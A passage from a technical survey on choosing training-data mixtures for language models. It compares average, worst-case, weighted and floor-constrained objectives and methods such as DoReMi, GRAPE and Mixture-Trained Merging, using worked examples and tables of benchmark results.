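B ranks higher if k is less than 10, and A ranks higher if k is more than 10. A large k brings the geometric mean close to the arithmetic mean. If k is barely large enough to keep the scores positive, the lowest score and its noise dominate the result. A random error of 0.05 matters ten times as much on a shifted score of 0.1 as on one of 1.0.

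Standardising scores may help high-scoring domains, however. The usual method subtracts a task's mean over the tested mixtures and divides by its standard deviation. Each score is then judged relative to other scores on the same task, so a model with 89% on HumanEval could count as lagging if most mixtures reached 92%. This would fix much of the problem in the safety and HumanEval examples, but it would also give extra weight to tasks whose scores differ mostly by chance.

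Some abilities still declined. *Thomson* reports the relative change in each area after this training stage:

| Area | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | +9.08% |
| Reasoning | +5.09% |
| Safety and values | +4.52% |
| Coding | −2.92% |
| Writing | −3.29% |

These figures compare the model before and after the stage, not the tuned mixture with the hand-made one, so they aren't per-domain drops in the sense used so far. The hand-made mixture might have lowered the coding score by more or by less. But the figures show that a mixture can have the best geometric mean of those tested and still leave the model worse at something than it was before. In the finished large model, writing was above the original Qwen3.5 (80.3 against 77.9), while coding was still below it (39.9 against 43.9). Other training stages contributed to both results.

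### Maximising the lowest score

A worst-case objective ignores everything except the domain that is doing worst:

maximise min[f₁(p), f₂(p), …, fₙ(p)]

The worst-case objective is the extreme member of a family of averages of the domain scores, [(f₁ʳ + … + fₙʳ) / n]^(1/r). Setting r = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting r approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting r fall towards minus infinity gives the minimum. Lowering r gives the lowest score more weight.

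In the invented example, reading scores 80 with no data at all, so it is never the lowest and receives nothing. Mathematics and coding divide the budget until their scores are equal:

20 + 60√a = 50 + 30√b, with a + b = 1

This gives mathematics 64% and coding 36%, and both score 68. The table compares the objectives. Its last column shows the largest fall in any subject relative to equal shares. For every objective, that fall is in reading.

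| Objective | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 54.6 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 69.2 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 73.1 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 72.6 | 4.3 |
| Geometric mean | 72.0 | 64.5 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | 68.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 5.8 |

The largest drop grows as the objective gives more weight to low scores. Maximising the lowest score protects coding, which ends slightly above its score at equal shares instead of 4 points below, but it lowers the reading score. If a developer's most critical domain is one where the model already does well, as safety often is, an objective that protects the weakest domain could make the critical one worse.

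Raw scores also don't reliably show which domain needs help, because some tests are harder than others. Of the four benchmarks that the 460-run study singled out, PopQA always has the lowest score. Maximizing the lowest of the four scores would therefore mean choosing the mixture by PopQA alone, based on differences of about a point. HumanEval would affect the choice only if its score fell by about 70 points.

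A developer who wants to prevent drops could instead maximise the smallest change from the reference mixture p⁰:

maximise min[f₁(p) − f₁(p⁰), …, fₙ(p) − fₙ(p⁰)]

In the invented example, maximizing the smallest change in score returns equal shares, the same mixture as the reference. Any other mixture lowers at least one subject's score, so its smallest change is negative, while the smallest change for equal shares is zero. This objective selects a different mixture only if one exists that beats the reference in every domain. Such mixtures sometimes exist, but a developer who wants more improvement than they offer has to accept a lower score in some domain.

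### How DoReMi works

Maximising the lowest score has a counterpart in training called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a fixed mixture of groups. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, so that the model does reasonably well on any mixture of those groups it might later be used on.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to choose a mixture without needing benchmarks. It measures how a domain is doing by its excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a reference model on the same text. Using raw loss would favour text that no model can predict well, such as lists of random numbers. Excess loss is high only where the reference model, which is the same size, has reached a lower loss.

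The method has three steps. The developer first trains a small reference model on a reference mixture, such as the hand-made shares of the Pile. Next comes a proxy model of the same size, trained with group DRO. Its objective is

min over θ, max over α, of α₁[L₁(θ) − L₁(ref)] + … + αₘ[Lₘ(θ) − Lₘ(ref)]

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters, Lᵢ is the loss on source domain i, and the weights α add up to 1. The maximum over α puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the proxy has to reduce the worst one.

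In practice the weights move gradually. At each training step, the program draws a batch equally from all the domains and computes each domain's excess loss λᵢ. It multiplies each weight by exp(λᵢ), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and spreads 0.1% of the total weight equally across the domains so that no weight reaches zero. It then updates the proxy model using the weighted loss. Suppose three domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. After one step their weights are 44%, 29% and 27%. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the first domain would have more than 97% of the weight.

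The developer then discards the proxy, averages the domain weights over all its training steps, and uses that average as the mixture for the large model. Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture for one with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The chosen mixture raised the share of Pile-CC from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%.

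Taken literally, the objective should hardly ever change the mixture. Suppose the reference model is the best possible model for its own mixture. No other model can then have a lower loss in every domain, because it would also have a lower loss on that mixture. The worst-case excess therefore can't fall below zero, which the reference model already achieves, so the reference mixture is a solution. This matches the invented example, where maximising the smallest change returned equal shares.

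DoReMi changes the mixture drastically because the proxy starts untrained and the weights respond to how slowly it catches up with the reference model in each domain. Xie and colleagues found that the weights change most early in training. The final mixture therefore reflects which domains the proxy was slow to learn, and the procedure doesn't check whether the large model ends up worse in a domain that lost data.

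The gap between the objective and the result also grows because the program counts a token's excess loss as zero when the proxy predicts that token better than the reference model does. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average excess is zero, but the program records 0.25. A domain where the two models' losses often differ widely can therefore seem to be falling behind even when their average losses are equal.

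### Does DoReMi prevent losses?

The original DoReMi experiments contain losses as well as the well-known success. The table gives results on the Pile's 22 domains for several combinations of proxy and final model sizes. The middle columns show the worst log-perplexity (lower is better) for the Pile's own shares and for DoReMi's.

| Proxy size | Final model size | Worst, Pile's shares | Worst, DoReMi | Domains that improved |
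|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 280 million | 2.39 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million | 8 billion | 1.71 | 1.46 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 8 billion | 1.71 | 1.58 | 22 of 22 |

Xie and colleagues also ran two intermediate sizes, 510 and 760 million parameters, with the proxy and the final model the same size. Across the four matched sizes, an average of 18 of the 22 domains improved. All 22 improved at the smallest size and 19 at the largest, so only about 15 or 16 must have improved at each of the two sizes in between. Yet the worst log-perplexity improved at every size, so an objective can help the worst domain while a quarter of the others get worse.

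Xie and colleagues suggest that all the domains could improve at 8 billion parameters because very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples. A model learns the first kind quickly and can't learn much from the second. The training mixture can then include less of both and more text from the domains in between, which also helps the model on the other domains. They construct a simple example where this works, but they offer the explanation only as a hypothesis.

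Later tests have been less favourable. *TANDEM* found DoReMi worse than equal shares in most domains, as described earlier. In their *Aioli* experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of SlimPajama's source domains. Relative to equal shares, DoReMi changed the average perplexity as follows:

| Source domains | Equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
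|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |

These figures are averages, but if the average of three perplexities rises by 6.9, at least one of them has risen by 6.9 or more. The reference model in these tests was trained on equal shares, so DoReMi did much worse than the mixture used as the baseline in its own objective. Both large failures involve GitHub together with web text. Chen and colleagues also searched for the mixture with much shorter runs. In both cases the shorter search gave a better mixture, though still one worse than equal shares, which suggests that the extra training had let the mixture weights drift in the wrong direction.

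The losses look milder in benchmark scores. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* trained billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of the Pile. DoReMi's mixture averaged 47.9 across 13 tests, compared with 45.8 for shares set by hand. Scores fell on three tests, by less than 0.2 points on two and by 2.3 points on MultiRC, a reading test. In a second case, focused on GitHub code and emails from the company Enron, the average rose by 0.5 points, but scores fell on four tests, including a drop of 7.8 points on one.

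That 7.8-point fall, from 46.6% to 38.8%, probably isn't serious. It was on QQP, which tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. Guessing would get about 50%, so the models had no skill at this to lose, and the score mostly reflects which of the two answers a model gives more often. For the same reason, the 7.9-point rise on QQP in the first case isn't evidence of improvement, though it supplied more than a quarter of the gain in the average.

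The same paper plots DoReMi's weights during training, and they swing widely from step to step. Averaging them over the run hides the swings but doesn't ensure that a second run would give a similar mixture. Xie and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own results. Their billion-parameter proxy put more weight on OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages, whereas the smaller proxy had put more weight on Pile-CC.

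### Giving priority to slow learners

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, apply group DRO to the benchmarks instead of the source domains. They keep two sets of weights and update both every 100 training steps. One set is the data mixture. The other says how much each target task matters at the moment, and it favours tasks with a low rate of improvement:

rate of improvement = (loss before a step − loss after it) / loss before it

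If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's falls from 1.0 to 0.95, the first has improved by 2.5% and the second by 5%, so the first gets more weight even though its loss fell by more. The program then raises the share of each source domain whose text moves the model toward lower loss on the heavily weighted tasks. If a task starts to get worse, its rate of improvement turns negative and its weight rises quickly.

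The earlier method DoGE is a useful control for GRAPE because it adjusts the mixture in much the same way but always gives every task equal weight, so it aims at the plain average. Fan and colleagues ran both methods with the same settings on models with 0.7 billion parameters, and compared them with a mixture with equal shares of 20 topics.

| Benchmark | Equal shares | DoGE (equal task weights) | GRAPE |
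|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 28.07 | 29.61 | 28.92 |
| ARC-Easy | 52.99 | 57.58 | 55.60 |
| SciQ | 84.00 | 86.40 | 84.50 |
| LogiQA | 28.57 | 25.96 | 28.58 |
| PIQA | 62.73 | 61.70 | 65.56 |
| HellaSwag | 32.33 | 31.05 | 34.19 |
| Average | 48.11 | 48.72 | 49.56 |

DoGE raised the average by 0.6 points but lowered three of the six scores. The 1.3-point drop on HellaSwag is the strongest evidence of a real loss, because the test has about 10,000 questions and a drop that size is nearly three standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. GRAPE raised five of the scores and left the sixth, LogiQA, unchanged. It scored 0.7 to 2 points below DoGE on the three science tests where DoGE did best, but had a higher average.

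This is the clearest evidence that a worst-case objective can prevent losses that an average would hide, but it comes from one run per method. The six tests in the table also guided the training, so the results don't show what happened to other abilities. At 125 million parameters, GRAPE beat equal shares on five of the six tests and scored 0.3 points lower on LogiQA.

Fan and colleagues also trained models on six widely spoken languages, such as English, Russian and Italian, to predict text in eight others that were not in the training data. Models trained with GRAPE did better in all eight than models trained with equal shares or DoGE. A mixture chosen with RegMix to improve the average helped slightly with Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but made the model worse at Dutch and Danish.

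However, slow improvement doesn't always mean that a task needs more data. A task can improve slowly because the mixture has too little relevant data, or because the model has already learned nearly everything it can. GRAPE divides by the whole loss, including the part that training can't remove, so it doesn't distinguish these cases and may devote data to a task that has little left to gain. In the larger model, the task weights became concentrated on a single difficult task late in training. The proof that GRAPE's task losses become more even over time also relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that language models don't satisfy.

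### Measuring each domain against its own best

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) redefines the worst domain as the one that has slipped furthest from its own best result. In the paper, a 3-billion-parameter student model learns to imitate three specialist teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student answers each prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's subject measures how far the student's word choices are from its own. The developer has to divide the training prompts among the subjects, which is a small-scale mixture problem.

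Plain group DRO handled noise badly. The subject with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps without abnormal spikes, the gap between the worst subject and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The domain with the worst measured result is often just the unluckiest, so a worst-case objective is subject to a form of the winner's curse. At one point a burst of errors in the code signal nearly doubled code's weight, from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end even though code was no longer the worst subject.

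The worst-case objective also depends on how "worst" is measured. When the researchers used the raw distance from the teacher as the loss, code received the entire budget because its distances are naturally large. Instruction following got almost no help, even though it had fallen furthest from its own best level. Dividing each domain's loss by its starting value corrects for the difference in scale, but a domain that improves a lot and then gets worse can still receive lower priority than one that has barely improved.

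Their own method, RDS-MOPD, therefore uses

hᵢ = log(current loss on i / lowest loss on i so far)

which is zero when a subject is at its best and grows as it slips. The method gives more prompts to subjects with a high h, up to a limit. It also cuts off extreme measurements and keeps the shares nearly equal when the differences are within the noise. The next table shows average scores over three seeds, except in the last column, which comes from a single run without the rule based on h. The LiveCodeBench rows are two editions of the same programming test.

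| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Plain group DRO | RDS-MOPD | RDS-MOPD without h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.25 | 23.85 | 26.72 | 26.20 |
| AIME25 | 23.30 | 24.69 | 26.09 | 25.89 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.42 | 23.37 | 23.79 | 23.65 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 21.30 | 22.07 | 23.01 | 22.86 |
| IFEval | 72.41 | 73.97 | 74.74 | 75.74 |
| IFBench | 21.03 | 23.42 | 23.08 | 23.00 |

Even plain group DRO beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks, despite its instability. RDS-MOPD beat plain group DRO on five of them, but most of that improvement remains when the rule based on h is switched off. The rule adds between 0.1 and 0.5 points on five benchmarks and lowers IFEval by a full point, even though instruction following had slipped furthest under plain group DRO. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from ignoring noise, and there is only weak evidence that the new definition of "worst"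 protects any domain.

When a developer trains a model that is already capable, a domain's own best level is still a more sensible reference than its raw loss. The model's starting level counts as an earlier best, so any decline from it shows up at once, even if the score is still high. In pretraining, the same rule would miss the losses in the invented example, because a model that never receives much reading data never becomes good at reading and has no earlier high score to decline from.

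## Can weights, floors or several objectives protect a chosen domain?

Weights, floors and multiple objectives can protect a chosen domain if the developer measures that domain, can predict how it responds to the mixture, and accepts a lower average. A weight makes a point in one domain count for more than a point in another. A floor sets the lowest score a mixture may have in a domain. A multi-objective search looks for a range of good compromises, and a person then chooses between them. In the invented example with mathematics, coding and reading, holding reading at its equal-share score lowers the average by 2.4 points and makes the loss in coding worse.

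### Weights

With weights, the developer looks for the mixture p that maximises

w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p)

where wᵢ is the importance of domain i. The plain average is the case where all the weights are equal.

Suppose the developer in the example triples the weight on reading. The best shares for mathematics, coding and reading change from 36:9:1 to 4:1:1. Reading rises from 81.5 to 84.1, but mathematics falls from 73.1 to 69.0 and coding from 63.3 to 62.2, and the unweighted average drops from 72.6 to 71.8. Coding, already 4 points below its score at equal shares, loses another point because the added reading data replaces about 15% of the coding data, as it does of the mathematics data.

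The developer can't tell from a weight of three how much the reading score will recover. Returning it to 85.8, its level at equal shares, requires a weight of 4.7.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Training only on a domain's own data, rather than on none of it, raises the score by 60 points in mathematics, 30 in coding and 10 in reading. A developer might reasonably divide each score by that range, so that every domain runs from 0 to 1, and then weight the three equally. The best mixture is then equal shares, because the rescaling has the same effect as weights of 1, 2 and 6 on the original scores. Two developers could therefore both weight the domains equally, but the one using the original scores would give mathematics 78% of the data and the one using rescaled scores would give it 33%.

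Bits-per-byte adds a further difficulty, since few people know what a hundredth of a bit is worth in right answers. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* puts the weights on predicted accuracy instead. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve

accuracy = C + A / [1 + exp(k₁L₁ + … + k_N L_N + B)]

where L₁ to L_N are losses on different validation sets and the other letters are fitted constants. An accurate fit took more than 200 validation sets, but one training run supplies many data points, because every saved checkpoint has its own losses and accuracies. The curve is flat at both ends, so the same improvement in loss can be worth several points of accuracy in one model and almost nothing in another.

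The best mixture can change with model size even when the weights stay fixed. With the paper's balanced weights, the best share of knowledge data grew as the model got larger, while the shares of mathematics and code shrank.

Several recent methods allow weights but offer no guidance on choosing them. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as a weighted sum with user-specified weights, but its printed algorithm minimises the plain mean. Poolside did choose weights that favoured coding for its AutoMixer search.

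### Floors and their price

A floor lets the developer state the result directly. The problem becomes

maximise [f₁(p) + … + fₙ(p)] / n

subject to fᵢ(p) ≥ fᵢ(p⁰) − Mᵢ for every protected domain i

where p⁰ is the reference mixture and Mᵢ is the largest drop the developer will accept. The table shows two versions for the invented example, with equal shares as the reference.

| Objective | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average |
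|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 54.6 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 69.2 |
| Plain average | 73.1 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 72.6 |
| Triple weight on reading | 69.0 | 62.2 | 84.1 | 71.8 |
| No domain may drop more than 2 points | 66.4 | 65.3 | 83.8 | 71.8 |
| Reading may not drop | 63.8 | 61.0 | 85.8 | 70.2 |

The triple weight and the 2-point floors give the same average, but the largest drop is 5.1 points with the weight and 2.0 with the floors. The floors spread the loss over coding and reading, while the weight reduces the loss in one but increases it in the other. Floors protect only the domains they are set for. When only reading has a floor, coding falls more than 6 points below its score at equal shares, a larger drop than when the mixture is tuned to the plain average.

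The mathematics of constrained problems also supplies a price for each floor. The mixture that solves the problem above also maximises

average + μ₁ × (f₁ − floor₁) + … + μₙ × (fₙ − floorₙ)

for some numbers μᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers. If a floor makes no difference to the answer, its multiplier is zero. Otherwise the multiplier is the number of points by which the average would fall if the developer raised that floor by one point.

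With the 2-point floors, the multiplier is 0.11 for coding and 0.64 for reading. A stricter floor on coding would lower the average only slightly, but an equally stricter one on reading would lower it about six times as much, because reading needs a lot of data to gain a point. The loss in average per point also grows as the floor rises. When the developer allows no drop in reading, the last point lowers the average by 1.25 points.

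The multipliers show which weights would have the same effect as the floors. In the example, a multiplier of μ is equivalent to a weight of 1 + 3μ, so the 2-point floors are equivalent to weights of 1, 1.3 and 2.9. A developer who had chosen those weights would have found the same mixture. With floors, the developer chooses how large a loss to tolerate, and the solver finds the weights.

Chen and colleagues don't use score floors in *Olmix*, but their surrogate would make it easy to add them. Its exponential formula predicts the bits-per-byte on benchmark i as cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p), where Aᵢ · p is a weighted sum of the shares. Keeping that prediction below some limit Lᵢ is the same as requiring

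Aᵢ · p ≤ log(Lᵢ − cᵢ)

Each protected benchmark therefore adds one linear inequality, and the solver that already finds the mixture with the best average can handle it. The solver would also detect if no mixture satisfied all the limits.

### Noisy predictions and safety margins

A floor applies to a domain's predicted score, and the real score may be lower. A search for the highest average usually selects a mixture whose predicted score for that domain is exactly at the floor. If the predictions are as likely to be too high as too low, the real score then falls below the floor half the time. In practice it will do so more often, because the search tends to select mixtures whose losses the surrogate underestimates, as in the winner's curse.

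Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a fitted optimum has to transfer from the mixtures tested to untested ones, and from small proxy models to the large model. A floor on a benchmark score has to transfer in the same way, so a benchmark can stay above the floor in every proxy run and still fall below it in the finished model.

The usual protection is a safety margin. If the prediction for domain i has a standard error of σᵢ, the developer requires

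predicted fᵢ(p) − 1.645σᵢ ≥ floorᵢ

which gives each floor about a 95% chance of holding if the errors follow a bell curve. The next table applies such margins to the 2-point floors on coding and reading.

| Standard error of the predictions | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 66.4 | 65.3 | 83.8 | 71.8 |
| 0.5 points | 62.4 | 66.1 | 84.6 | 71.0 |
| 1 point | 57.3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 69.9 |

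Without prediction errors, tuning with floors gains 2.6 points over equal shares. When the predictions have a standard error of 1 point, that gain shrinks by three quarters, and the tuned mixture ends up close to its starting point. More accurate predictions are therefore worth the extra resources, because they let the developer move further from the reference mixture at the same risk.

Meeting every floor gets harder as the number of floors grows, just as a harmless mixture will rarely pass 17 non-inferiority tests at once. To have a 95% chance that 17 independent floors all hold, the developer would need a margin of about 2.75 standard errors above the floor on every benchmark.

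Baniecki and colleagues tried a related method, scaling each source domain's estimated benefit by its standard error. Their results suggest this can improve the chosen mixture. The search relies less on sources whose effects are uncertain, but the method doesn't guarantee a minimum score in any evaluation domain.

Whatever the margin, the finished model still has to pass a test of its own, ideally the non-inferiority test.

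### One surrogate per task

A floor on the coding score requires a prediction of that score, so a developer can't enforce one with a surrogate that predicts only the average. Changing the weights is easier, because a developer who has kept the separate scores can compute a new weighted average for every proxy run and refit the surrogate without training more proxy models.

Separate surrogates also seem to help when the goal is the plain average. Chen and colleagues compared using one surrogate per task, one per family of tasks, and one for the whole average, and trained billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual results on mixtures not used for fitting.

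| Surrogates | Average bits-per-byte (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One per task | 0.765 | 0.983 |
| One per family | 0.777 | 0.958 |
| One for the average | 0.774 | 0.866 |

Surrogates for single tasks predict better than one for the average, even though single tasks are noisier, because the tasks respond to the mixture in different ways and one exponential curve can't fit them all. The benefit in the finished models was only about 1%, and the family surrogates did slightly worse than the single one despite fitting better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the step from small models to large ones.

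The correlation of 0.983 probably overstates how well a surrogate can predict whether a floor will hold. It must refer to the average, the only thing that surrogate predicts, where errors on separate tasks partly cancel. In another of their tests, the correlation for individual tasks was about 0.80 with 118 proxy runs. A surrogate can therefore be excellent at finding the best average but mediocre at predicting whether one benchmark will drop.

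Fitting one surrogate per task takes no more training runs than fitting one for the average, because the developer can test the same proxy models on every benchmark. With the linear surrogate that Baniecki and colleagues use, changing the benchmarks' weights takes almost no work. Each source's estimated benefit to a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its estimated benefits to the separate benchmarks.

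The choice of proxy mixtures matters more. When Baniecki and colleagues drew mixtures of 288 source domains close to the natural proportions, HellaSwag scores varied only a fifth as much as they did with more extreme mixtures. None of the surrogates they tried could predict those scores well, even from 1,024 runs. In their own method, each mixture gives every source either its maximum share or nothing, except for at most one source that takes the rest of the budget. This helps in setting floors, because the developer sees how every benchmark changes when a source is missing. A linear surrogate would still miss a sudden fall, such as the one that seems to occur in safety when almost no safety data is left.

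*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* also plans the proxy runs instead of drawing them at random, choosing the set of mixtures that minimizes the average uncertainty of the predictions. In a simulation based on the RegMix runs, the planned sets still ranked mixtures correctly with about 25% fewer runs. A developer who cares about floors could use the freed runs to repeat those near the floors.

### Limits on repeated data

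A limit on how often a model may train on the same text can make a floor impossible to meet. Suppose the example has only enough reading text for 5% of the training run. With at most four passes over that text, reading can have no more than 20% of the budget, and its score can't exceed 84.5. No mixture can then keep the reading score at 85.8, which would take 6.7 passes even if repeated text were as useful as new text.

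Chen and colleagues tested where to apply a four-pass limit. When they applied it only to the proxy mixtures, the search still proposed a mixture that repeated one domain five times. Applying it to both the proxy mixtures and the final search gave an average bits-per-byte of 0.786. Applying it only to the final search gave 0.765, the best of the three. They think the restricted proxies covered too little of the range of possible mixtures. The same reasoning probably applies to score floors, since a surrogate must be fitted to some mixtures that break a floor to predict which others will.

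A limit of four passes may be too strict for a scarce domain that the developer wants to protect. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model tolerates much more repetition of a scarce source when the rest of the mixture is general text, which seems to keep the model from overfitting. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same work. In more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 to 936 million parameters, the best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20. That many passes was best for the scarce domain itself, and might not improve the average over all domains. But the result suggests that a developer who can't meet a floor within four passes should try allowing more passes before giving up the floor.

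*Mix, Don't Tune* gives another reason not to set floors by loss alone. It studied models trained on a language with little text, mixed with a second language. Mixing had the same effect on loss as having 2 to 3 times the text in the scarce language, but the same effect on benchmark accuracy as having 2 to 13 times the text.

### The Pareto front

A developer who can't settle on weights or floors in advance can still identify which mixtures are worth considering. One mixture dominates another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. The mixtures that no other mixture dominates make up the Pareto front. Every sensible choice is on the front, whatever the weights, because for any mixture off it, some mixture on it scores higher in at least one domain and no lower in the others.

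Changing the weights step by step and solving the problem each time is the easiest way to trace the front. In the invented example this finds all of it, since every score has diminishing returns. It also works for the exponential surrogate in Olmix. But it can fail with real scores. Suppose a developer has three mixtures to choose from:

| Mixture | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
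| B | 68 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 90 |

None of the three mixtures dominates another, so all three are on the front. With equal weights, A and C average 70 and B averages 68. Giving coding more weight widens A's lead over B, and giving reading more weight widens C's. No choice of weights therefore selects B, although it is the only mixture that meets a floor of 60 in both domains. This front is non-convex, meaning that it sags in the middle. That can happen when a skill appears only after a model has seen a lot of the relevant data, because a mixture that divides the data evenly may then include too little for either skill.

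Measuring the trade-off between domains can also show that a small share of the training data is enough to protect one of them. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) fine-tuned a model on mathematics and on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on mathematics alone reduced the model's inference score from 81.0% to 16.5%. With one inference example for every 15 in mathematics, the score was 83.8%, close to the 86.2% from training on inference alone. A floor at the original score would have ruled out mathematics-only training and allowed all the mixed ratios tested.

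Fronts become less useful as the number of objectives grows. If the scores of 76 mixtures on 17 benchmarks were unrelated random numbers, each mixture would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dominated by another, so practically all would be on the front. With three objectives, only about 13 would be on it. Real scores are correlated, which makes the front smaller, but noise in many benchmarks still makes bad mixtures look like reasonable compromises. A developer would do better to combine the benchmarks into a few domain scores first.

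### Searching for the front

Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation extends the search in ADMIRE-BayesOpt from one score to several. It usually fits a separate Gaussian process to each objective. (A multi-task version fits the domains jointly, so that a result in one also improves the predictions for related ones.)

The program then needs a way to decide which mixture to try next. A common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that the mixtures found so far dominate, counted from a fixed reference point. Suppose one mixture scores 70 in the first domain and 60 in the second, another scores 60 and 70, and the reference point is 50 in both. Together the two mixtures dominate an area of 300. A third mixture that scores 65 in both domains has the same average, so a search for the best average would gain nothing from it. But it adds 25 to the area because it offers a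 new compromise between the domains.

Such a search can include floors as constraints. Matsumoto, Ishikura and Karasuyama (2026), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Approach to Constrained Multi-Fidelity Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, define a feasible Pareto front, which contains only options that meet every constraint. Their program models each objective and constraint separately, and multiplies the probabilities of meeting each constraint to get the probability of meeting them all. It can also run approximate tests that use fewer resources, and it scores each test by how much it is expected to reveal about the feasible front relative to the resources it uses. This closely matches the problem of choosing a data mixture with small proxy models. However, the researchers tested the program on artificial functions and on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, so we don't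 know how well it would handle language-model mixtures.

### Mixture-Trained Merging

In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied both a multi-objective search and floors to language models. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, for mathematics, code and instruction following.

The method relies on merging, or taking a weighted average of the parameters of several models trained from the same starting point. *MergeMix* (2026) had shown that a merged model can approximate one trained on the corresponding data mixture. For example, a merge that gives the mathematics model a weight of 0.6 behaves roughly like a model trained on 60% mathematics data. In a check against 12 full training runs, merged models predicted the ranking of the overall scores with a correlation above 0.9. A developer can therefore test many mixtures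 by merging a few trained models, without further training.

Kim and colleagues train one model, or branch, per objective and then repeat three steps:

1. They merge the branches with many different weights and test every merge on all the objectives. A hypervolume-based search picks the weights to try.
2. The merge with the highest mean score becomes the starting point for the next round.
3. For each branch k, they look for the merge that does best on objective k while every other objective j stays above a floor:

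maximise Fₖ(α) subject to Fⱼ(α) ≥ τⱼ for every j ≠ k

Here α is the list of merge weights, Fⱼ is the score on objective j, and the floor τⱼ could be the score of the previous round's model. The weights that solve this problem determine the branch's next training mixture, so the mathematics branch starts with only mathematics data and later gets some code and instructions.

Training the branches on mixtures makes them easier to combine. When the researchers merged pure specialists in mathematics and code, accuracy on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) fell from about 85% to below 50% as the code model's weight increased. When they instead trained each branch on 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other, the merged model stayed strong in both subjects over a wide range of weights. This makes it much more likely that some choice of weights meets all the floors.

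The repeated version of the method had the highest average for both models. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 82.4% on MATH-500, compared with 84.4% for the mathematics specialist and 53.9% for the code specialist. A simple merge of the specialists scored 83.1%, so the method with the best average was not the best at mathematics, although the 0.7-point gap between it and the simple merge is small enough to be noise.

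A larger loss appeared when Kim and colleagues reused the training mixtures and merge weights they had found for Qwen3-4B on a model with half a billion parameters, without a new search:

| Method | MATH-500 | MBPP+ (programming) | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of specialists | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| Training on equal shares | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Mixture-Trained Merging | 32.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |

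Mixture-Trained Merging had the highest average, by 3.4 points, but the lowest mathematics score, 5 points below the equal merge. That gap is more than two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. The floors had been applied to a different model and were not reapplied to this one.

The floors also apply only to the choice of training mixtures for the branches. According to the paper's main text, the final model is the merge with the highest mean, so one objective can still fall if the others rise enough. An appendix instead describes a final choice that prioritizes the weakest objective. Neither rule guarantees a minimum score in every domain. A developer who wanted that guarantee would have to apply the floors to the final choice too, which would take no extra training because the merges have already been scored.

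### The cost in training runs

Weights and floors add little compute to a mixture search that already keeps separate scores. The proxy models use most of the compute. The table estimates their compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens, and compares it with the compute for the billion-parameter model in the same paper.

| Search | Proxy models | Cost relative to the final model |
|---|---|---|
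| Olmix, 24 domains (recommended minimum) | 75 with 30 million parameters | 7% |
| LinMix, 24 domains | 512 with 30 million parameters | 48% |
| LinMix, 288 domains | 1,024 with 60 million parameters | 384% |

These percentages look high because the final models are small. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, even training the 1,024 proxies would take less than 2% as much compute as the final run.

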